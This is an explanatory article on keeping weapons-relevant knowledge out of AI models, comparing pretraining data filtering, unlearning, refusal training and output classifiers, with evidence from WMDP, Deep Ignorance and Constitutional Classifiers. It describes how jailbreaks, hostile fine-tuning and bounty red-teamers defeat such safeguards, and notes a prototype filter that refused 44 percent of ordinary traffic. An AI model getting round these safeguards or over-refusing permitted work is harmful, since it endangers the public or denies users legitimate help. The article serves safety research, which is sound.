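# Filtering dangerous knowledge out of AI systems: the case for it, the case against it, and the evidence

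## What counts as dangerous knowledge, and where a filter can sit

In AI safety, filtering means trying to keep a model from giving anyone material help toward mass harm. A *data filter* removes hazardous material from the model's training data. An *output filter* checks requests and answers while people use the model and blocks the hazardous ones. Developers often use both on the same model, and researchers disagree about how well either works.

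*Dangerous knowledge* means information or skill that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Much of it is *dual-use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. People who develop vaccines or defend computer networks need much of what an attacker would need.

### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rulebook that the maker of ChatGPT applies to its most capable models, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks an area of ability only if it passes five tests. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, evaluators must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same person could not have caused it at the same cost with the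 tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry pass as a single category, and so does cybersecurity. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a lesser watch list. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework is still the foundation of its approach.

The thresholds depend on whom a model could help. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful assistance toward creating a known threat. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sets a similar threshold for helping people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new kinds of weapon.

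All of these lines rest on the idea of *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. The same paragraph can therefore be harmless to an expert who already knows it and decisive for a novice. A filter works only from the text of a document or an exchange, without knowing what the reader already knows, and much of the argument about filters starts from this mismatch. Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold assumes a world with nothing better than the best models of 2023, so a model can cross a threshold even if a rival's model already gives the same help.

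Biology is the standard case because the potential harm is large and because expertise has been one of the main barriers. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones on grounds of severity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recounts an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, that better models are lowering the expertise biological misuse requires. It is much less clear how much this raises the real risk, since making a weapon involves practical obstacles that no chatbot removes. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the law blog Inside Privacy, notes that the international expert report found substantial uncertainty on this point.

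Cybersecurity has become more pressing lately. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved. But cyber knowledge is awkward to remove, because much of it is skill that grows out of ordinary programming, and defenders use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. That is probably one reason public experiments on removing knowledge focus more on biology.

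### From training data to answer

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, software adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well across a very large collection of writing. The model learns most of what it knows about biology at this stage, so this is the earliest place to intervene.

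*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such data filter. It first checks every document against a list of suspect terms. This step takes little computation, and about nine documents in ten pass without further review. The rest go to a *classifier*, a smaller model that sorts text into classes, here hazardous and harmless. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is hazardous, and the filter drops those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but also produces more *false positives*, harmless documents that the filter treats as hazardous. The whole process added less than one percent to the computation used for training.

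A *biological foundation model* trains on DNA or protein sequences, which are long strings of letters that stand for chemical units, and it produces new sequences or predictions about existing ones. A data filter for a language model removes facts in the form of papers and discussions, but a filter for a biological model removes stretches of sequence. The developer can't identify these by telltale vocabulary and has to choose them by other means, such as where each sequence came from. The filtered model then lacks examples of the patterns it would need to design or assess similar sequences.

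The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports that data filtering is becoming more common for biological tools. Refusals and output monitoring remain theoretical for these tools, in part because it is hard to define a dangerous output. Even so, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguard, according to the think tank BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a digest of the expert report of the same name.

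After pretraining, developers *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. *Refusal training* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline hazardous requests it could answer. The developer shows it examples of good refusals or rewards the responses that human raters prefer. The knowledge remains in the model, so a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that makes the safeguards fail, can still draw it out. Developers worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a whole class of hazardous requests, because someone who finds one can reuse it for every later question in that class.

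*Unlearning* targets the knowledge itself by changing a trained model so that it no longer shows something it had learned. In one common approach, extra training disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps it steady on harmless text. It is an open question whether such methods remove the knowledge or only make it hard to reach.

The last place a filter can sit is the conversation itself. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 that shows how an output filter can work. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model produces it, so the system can cut off a reply midway. Slower, more thorough checks run afterwards. Access controls also limit who may use the model and on what terms. In its current policy, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, with exemptions for trusted users.

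### Who holds the weights

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model, as it does with a *closed* model. Users send text to the company's computers and get text back, and the model's parameters, or weights, never leave the company. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. The developer cannot see what people do with the model or recall the copies, which makes a large difference to how well the safeguards work.

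| Safeguard | Where it acts | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Pretraining data | Train the missing material back in, or supply it in the prompt |
| Unlearning | Trained model | Fine-tune the model to restore the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Trained model | Fine-tune the refusals away |
| Output filter | Requests and answers | Run the model without the filter |
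| Access controls | The developer's service | Skip them, since there is no account to open |

Every safeguard in the table can be defeated, but the effort required varies enormously. Anyone who can run the model can leave out an output filter. Teaching a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training takes suitable data, computing time and some competence. *Tamper resistance* is how much work it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the model itself. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the filtering study, claims resistance but not robustness. EleutherAI does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on high-quality hazardous data, and hopes only to stop people who cannot get much of it. Users can also remove safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose.

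The distinction between open and closed models is less sharp than the table suggests. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, so those customers can do part of what an owner of the weights could do. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has, in effect, an open-weight model, so Anthropic's policy addresses theft alongside misuse by ordinary customers. Open-weight models also trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so an ability that only a guarded service offers today may soon appear in a model that anyone can download.

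### How researchers measure success

A developer who has removed dangerous knowledge from a model would like to test that it is gone, but publishing a test on how to make weapons would itself be dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are close to the hazardous material but don't contain it. A question may cover a precursor of the dangerous knowledge, a neighboring topic or one component. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The biology part, *WMDP-Bio*, has about 1,200 questions and is now a common test of filters and unlearning. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

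Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public WMDP-Bio questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP-Bio tracks knowledge of more hazardous facts, but it doesn't show whether facts are what a would-be attacker lacks.

According to the designers, a model that scores poorly probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous. It may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A person would still have to carry out those steps with real equipment and troubleshoot any that fail. O'Brien and colleagues add that WMDP-Bio doesn't test abilities such as interpreting images and using software tools, either of which could matter in a laboratory. Measuring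 uplift directly would require comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

WMDP-Bio is flawed even as a test of facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, so a model could score far above chance while knowing no biology. They made two versions to address this. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868 questions. The other hides the choices and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, so the model can't compare them. Results on either version are more trustworthy than a raw WMDP-Bio score.

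Low scores need careful interpretation too, because a model may have knowledge that something is suppressing, and suppression can be undone. Researchers therefore run attack tests, in which they try to make the safeguard fail. They may craft prompts, interfere with the model's internal activity, or fine-tune it on hazardous text and measure how fast its score rises. They may also give the model the relevant passage and see whether it can use it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, since there may be a more effective attack that nobody has tried.

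A filter can also remove knowledge it was meant to leave. Researchers usually check for this with a general-knowledge exam, most often MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to physics, along with tests of reading comprehension and common sense. These detect broad damage well but are weaker on the fields closest to the removed material, where losses seem most likely. To test for harm to legitimate biology, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for separating wanted from unwanted knowledge, but it also means the model could become much less useful to a virologist without a change in the headline scores.

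### Three positions

Few people in this debate want only one safeguard, and most developers describe their own approach as layered. They disagree about which layer to rely on most.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data is the surest protection, because a jailbreak cannot extract what a model never learned. The protection also remains when the weights are copied elsewhere.

*Output filtering.* Hazardous and useful science overlap too much to separate in the training data, so developers should let the model learn both and filter users' requests and the model's responses, with exemptions for vetted users.

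Neither a data filter nor an output filter is likely to be enough. A capable model can infer, look up or relearn what a data filter removed, and it may show *emergent abilities*, which appear in larger models and which nobody foresaw from smaller ones. Determined users get round output filters. Part of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, for example from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

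## The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training, unlearning and output filters all deal with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Supporters of data filters would rather the model never learned it, so that there is nothing dangerous to extract or steal.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body), argue, for example, that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a question. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning can make a model willing to help, but it will be of little use if it lacks the knowledge.

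Their doubts about the alternatives rest on evidence that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. They quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more training brings them back. In earlier studies, safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, often within a few dozen. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text.) *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, argues similarly that unlearning methods struggle to remove harmful content completely without damaging other abilities, so it is better to filter that content out before the model learns it.

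The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove most other safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues think closed models would benefit too. Classifiers that screen requests stop many attacks but probably not all of them, and an attack that gets through would then reach a model with less dangerous knowledge to extract. Filtering could also help a developer show that a model is safe. If many different attempts to tamper with the model all fail to bring out a dangerous ability, the most likely explanation is that the ability isn't there. Those failed attempts would be stronger evidence of safety than a safeguard that nobody has broken yet.

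Proponents also see a use for one of filtering's weaknesses, which is that a filtered model can still use a hazardous passage in its prompt. A company that runs its own model could keep dual-use science in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users.

A simpler argument is that many models don't need to know everything. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) quotes Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who asked at a hearing in October why developers train models "on everything in the world entirely" when a public service might want them only for specific tasks.

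All of this concerns knowledge and doesn't carry over to behavior in general. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and one other team removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model can learn rudeness, or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, from almost any text, whereas technical facts come from a small set of documents. If they are right, a filter for weapons knowledge can't replace refusal training, because the two address different problems.

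### How the filter works

A modern training set holds hundreds of millions of documents, so *Deep Ignorance* relies mostly on a word list, a first pass that needs little computing power. It flags any document that contains at least two of about 6,000 terms typical of writing close to bioweapons research. O'Brien and colleagues ran it over more than 400 million documents on ordinary processors.

Many harmless documents also contain such terms. Advice to cover your cough mentions pathogens, and so does most of a microbiology textbook. The classifier, trained on roughly 200,000 examples, is meant to recognize these documents so that they stay in the training data. The complete run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

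Removing documents leaves less science in the training set, which may make the model worse at science generally. O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These are mostly harmless texts that share vocabulary with the hazardous ones, so the model still trains on plenty of biology.

They used this complete procedure for only part of the training, though. Their models trained first on a large body of web text and then, for the last eleventh of the training, on a mixture with more specialist material. For the web text, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, 8.4 percent of the total. They tried two filters on the final mixture. The "strong" filter again dropped every flagged document, 9.4 percent of the total. The "weak" filter also used the classifier, dropped 5 percent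 of documents and replaced them with cleared ones.

The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* overstates the filter's precision when it describes the method as removing only the relevant material, around 8 to 9 percent of the data. That figure is what the word list alone removes, and in the final mixture the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list had flagged. The researchers made the filter deliberately blunt because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

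### What the filtered models knew

*Deep Ignorance* is well designed to measure the effect of filtering. Most research on safeguards starts from a finished model because training one is expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues trained several from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The models had the same architecture, training settings and amount of training text, so any difference between them comes from the filter.

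On the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer choices, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. With the choices visible they did somewhat better, but still clearly worse than the unfiltered model. General knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense stayed about the same, and some general scores rose. The strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and the weak filter did not, so the replacement text probably helped. O'Brien and colleagues had expected more damage from removing so much text, and they concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

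They also compared the filter with *circuit breaking*, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Earlier tests had ranked it as the most tamper-resistant of the methods that developers apply after pretraining. The results depend a great deal on the kind of attack:

| Test | Data filter | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, choices visible | Clearly better than no safeguard | Slightly better than the filter |
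| WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | About chance | Slightly worse than the filter |
| Prompt with example questions and answers | Some protection | More protection |
| Prompt optimized by a program | More protection on average | Less protection |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | No change | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on papers about the removed topics | Stays below the unfiltered model | Soon returns to the unfiltered level |

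Filtering and circuit breaking work about equally well against someone who can only type questions, and circuit breaking takes much less compute because it works on a finished model. Filtering holds up better when someone alters the weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from it.

An attack that interferes with a model's internal activity was the one partial exception. It worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the answer choices were visible, but failed when the choices were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at multiple-choice tests without teaching them any biology.

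The most important test was hostile retraining, in which the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the topics they had filtered out. By their count, this attack was larger than any in the comparable studies they reviewed, and the filter's protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. The filtered models held out in that sense, but their scores did rise during retraining. Stephen Casper of AISI, one of the two lead authors, said in the University of Oxford announcement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That overstates the result, since the model did acquire some of the missing knowledge, though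 slowly.

The attack was also small, using 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 550 billion used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues say this is "not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect suitable text to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

The experiment probably overstates the filter's effectiveness in one respect, because the researchers built their word list from the same collection of scientific papers that the WMDP-Bio questions came from. This made the filter unusually well matched to the test. A developer who wants to remove real weapons knowledge has no complete list of what matters, and would have to decide which parts of biology are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided this problem by using the existing test as their target. However,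 they also used the same papers as the retraining material, which made the attack harder to resist.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that this would make them even harder to retrain than leaving the material out. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This didn't work: the models were perhaps a little slower to learn the real material later, but their scores on the hazardous topics often went up. Even wrong text may familiarize a model with a subject's vocabulary, which helps on a multiple-choice test. Leaving the papers out was simpler and did at least as well.

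### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, also in August 2025. They covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and put most of their effort into the classifier.

The researchers compared six ways to spot hazardous documents. The one that needed the least compute looked for names on a list. The one that needed the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, to judge each document against written rules. No labeled set of hazardous documents was available for testing, so the researchers had language models write hazardous and harmless examples. Sonnet did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no errors. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the small model to scan the documents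 and tried adding Sonnet as a second check.

The model trained on that combination's output scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, even though the combination should have been the best filter. The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues think real documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to compare classifiers. A classifier that scores well on labeled examples is therefore not guaranteed to be a good filter. The reliable way to find out is to train a model on the filtered data, which is slow and expensive.

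For the main result, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of documents. On a set of multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy was 33.7 percent without filtering and 30.8 percent with it, which the researchers describe as a 33 percent reduction in accuracy above chance.

A drop of 2.9 points may not look like a third of anything. But guessing alone earns about 25 percent, and only the part of the score above that reflects knowledge:

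- Without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
- With the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
- Share that remains: 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67, or about two-thirds. The filter removed the other third.

Suppose the model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and otherwise guesses. On a hundred questions, a score of 33.7 percent then means that it knew about 12 answers, and a score of 30.8 percent means that it knew about 8. The 33 percent figure fairly describes that drop, but it is calculated from two small numbers. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published margin of 0.4 points on each makes the figure uncertain by five or six percentage points in either direction.

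Chen and colleagues found that, at the setting they chose, filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or high-school and college-level chemistry and biology. Mathematics performance improved at some settings and worsened at others. When they made the filter more aggressive, chemistry and biology declined first, as one would expect from the overlap between useful and hazardous science.

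In both experiments, filtering lowered hazardous knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere, but the size of the reduction differed. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8 to 9 percent of their documents, and their model scored close to chance on a test matched to their filter. Anthropic's filtered model kept two-thirds of the measurable knowledge, which was limited to begin with. Chen and colleagues don't give the share of documents they removed, so it is hard to tell whether a heavier filter would have closed the gap. They also left retraining their model to future work.

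O'Brien welcomed the Anthropic result but found it hard to reconcile with the negative results OpenAI had reported on data filtering. Outsiders can't tell which result is more typical without knowing how each company filtered and tested.

### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, say they filter pretraining data for harmful content. None specified what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked that the filter had worked. EleutherAI suggests that companies may withhold these details to protect their training methods from competitors and to avoid copyright lawsuits over the data.

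The phrase "harmful content" can also cover very different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining data filtering as one of the two parts of the Beam language model's safety work. The filter removed sexual content, personal information and duplicate text. The developers plan to add detection tailored to "individual harms" later. Nothing in the description indicates that they removed weapons knowledge, though a reader who saw only that they filter their data for safety could easily assume they had.

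Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It removed the data from both the text and the practice tasks used later in training. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". It announced the model in October and planned to publish the weights by early November.

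Moonshot also published a comparison, which is rare. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and a similar version without the safeguards scored 90.5 percent. The filtered model failed about twice as often but still outperformed its predecessor. O'Brien called these results "pretty weak" and worried that the public would remember the filter but overlook the numbers. The results are consistent with the suspicion that hacking knowledge is harder to remove than biology knowledge. O'Brien had earlier hoped that someone could separate hacking from ordinary programming, and noted that he had once expected biology to be difficult too.

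Developers of biological foundation models are clearer about what they leave out, perhaps because categories of sequences are easier to name than categories of ideas. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), data filtering has been the preferred safeguard for such models. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

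Some developers have cited filtering as a reason to publish their weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, and finds it effective and selective in protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Vagueness about filtering is more serious when the weights are published, because the company can no longer tighten its output filters if the data filter turns out to be weak, as it could if it ran the model itself. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for evidence before the release.

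Not every open-weight developer relies on filtering. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released its Inkling models after safety tests, including one in which it fine-tuned them to bring out their worst behavior. It concluded that they added little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it is interested in using data curation to reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialized knowledge, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

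### Limits and second thoughts

The people who make this case are fairly open about how little they have tested. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are small, handle only text and were not trained to follow instructions or act as assistants. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so even that version was weaker than other open models of its size. A system that can plan experiments, read images and use software might be able to use scraps of knowledge that a small model can't. The researchers also warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, although they regard building better classifiers as an ordinary engineering problem.

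*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. This is encouraging, but the study used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it was far from a test on a leading system.

O'Brien and colleagues, who did not propose relying on the filter alone, also added circuit breaking to their filtered models. The combination resisted attacks that used prompts or interfered with the model's internal activity better than either method did separately. The methods partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, since the filter limits what a model knows and circuit breaking disrupts its use of hazardous text that someone supplies. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who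 both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage.

By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had become more worried about how people were using his work. He wrote that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of data filtering. Its main aim was to show what a filter can do, and he now thinks it should have put more emphasis on how a filter fails once a model's weights are public. He fears that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, when he regards it as the simplest available measure.

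O'Brien has also changed his mind about an argument he and his co-authors made in 2025. They reasoned that a model which depends on documents from a search tool gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. That seemed reasonable when people mostly used models to answer questions. O'Brien now has AI agents running his experiments around the clock, and he finds them enormously helpful even though he knows how to program. By analogy, someone who already has the documents could still get a great deal of help from an agent that does the work.

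O'Brien still thinks filtering prevents a model from learning something in the first place. He expects aggressive filters to "work for a time" and then to fail as models become more capable. He wants open-weight developers to invest now in a way to stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it, but he says the science for this doesn't yet exist.

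## The case for filtering what the model is asked and what it says

Anthropic has tried data filters on its models, but for chemical and biological weapons it chose to rely on output filters. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, explained why in a post on X in early 2026.

Wei acknowledged that a data filter that worked would remove most of the worry about jailbreaks and stolen weights. But when Anthropic removed only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models lost relatively little ability in those fields. Removing more text gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make the models much less useful to scientists, and Wei was not convinced that the lower risk was worth it.

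Wei also expected data filters to become less effective as models rely more on search tools and less on what they learned in training. An output filter checks the conversation wherever the information came from, and the company can retrain it when a new jailbreak or threat appears. But Wei limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons. Removing text from the training data might still make sense for subjects with almost no legitimate use, or for papers on how developers keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

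This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who had reported a one-third cut in measurable weapons knowledge at the same company months earlier. The two accounts may differ mainly in their standards, since Wei wanted models that were "truly unhelpful" on the subject. Opinion at Anthropic also varies. Rathi and Radford, whose study also carries an Anthropic affiliation, describe safeguards added after pretraining as a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game".

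### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's experience, but he thought people needed more evidence before they moved toward or away from data filters. Wei's post gave no figures, so O'Brien asked how much dangerous ability had fallen and how much related useful knowledge had been lost. He asked whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, and whether Anthropic had replaced what it removed with harmless biology, as his own team had. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

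He also questioned the trade-off itself. Perhaps only a small group of scientists needs dual-use biology, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could then train one model on filtered data for more than 99 percent of its users, continue training a copy on the removed material, and offer that copy only to biologists who register in advance.

Anthropic has looked for a cheaper way to do something similar. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company calls data filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants one version with advanced virology and another without it has to train two models. O'Brien's plan would avoid much of that cost, since both versions would share most of their training. Anthropic and an outside collaborator, AE Studio, tested GRAM, a method that adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each dual-use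 subject. Only that group learns from training texts on its subject, so the developer can later delete the group and most of the knowledge with it.

One training run with four such subjects gives 16 possible versions of the model. GRAM worked about as well as data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. No Claude model uses the method. For now, an output filter is the simpler way to give people different levels of access, because the developer can exempt a vetted laboratory without changing the model.

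Wei's point about search tools can be taken further. Even with a perfect data filter, a model with web access could look up the missing papers, so the developer would still need a second safeguard to stop the model from using them. If that safeguard works, the developer could have left the papers in the training data. However, no output filter has stopped every attack, and the argument doesn't apply to open-weight models. O'Brien replied that developers of closed models can debate how much science to give up only because they have other safeguards.

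### Why refusal training needs a second check

With refusal training, the same network decides whether to answer a question and writes the answer. A prompt that changes how the model interprets the request can therefore both defeat the safeguard and get the answer. With a separate classifier, an attacker has to get a harmful answer out of the main model without the classifier flagging the exchange. The developer can also retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

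Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much protection each layer of Anthropic's system adds. They tested several versions of the system on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier one. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail that a model without safety training would normally give.

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
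|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The figure is low even for the unprotected model, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that their meaning changed. The comparison may understate how well refusal training works, because the participants had been attacking a model that already had it and would have favored prompts they expected to get past it. Refusal training probably works better against people who ask directly.

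Developers keep refusal training because it covers subjects for which they have no classifier and adds no computation to each request. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Some developers also filter the training data. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from an open-weight model's pretraining data with filters it had already used for GPT-4o, according to the model's documentation, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

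### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the system should allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The constitution has to list permitted subjects because otherwise the classifier blocks too much ordinary chemistry.

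A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers covering every category on both lists. Software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers also add harmless questions from contractors to reduce false positives.

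Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on this material. The *input classifier* reads the whole request. The *output classifier* has a harder job, because the user sees the answer appear piece by piece and the system can't take back what the user has already read. After every token, the classifier therefore estimates

p(the complete answer is harmful | the text so far).

If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer at that point. In training, every opening stretch of a harmful answer is labeled harmful, like the whole answer, so the classifier learns to detect early signs of harm. The researchers chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives below a fixed limit.

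To cover a new threat, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. This takes far less work than changing a data filter, which would require pretraining the large model again. The method also extends to other subjects. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight multilingual classifier, uses a constitution that covers fraud, self-harm and harassment as well as weapons.

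### The first generation under attack

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave participants ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine included answers with at least that much detail to more than six. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, counting all of that person's reports together.

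But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. That made it too restrictive to sell, and a filter that blocks so much should be hard to beat.

The researchers used the best participant's result to estimate how the classifiers would affect a project with many steps. They assumed a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration, and assuming independence makes it optimistic. Someone who finds a prompt that works for one step will probably try it on the next, and with a universal jailbreak the chance of getting through all ten steps is hardly lower than for one.

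Next they built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted subjects. It covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Without the classifiers, 86 percent succeeded, and with them 4.4 percent did. (The 86 percent is far above the 14 percent in the earlier comparison because the researchers had discarded attempts that failed even on a model without safety training.)

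The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. The 0.38-point increase was measured with a fairly narrow filter. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74 percent.

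In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get past the practical version of the filter on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

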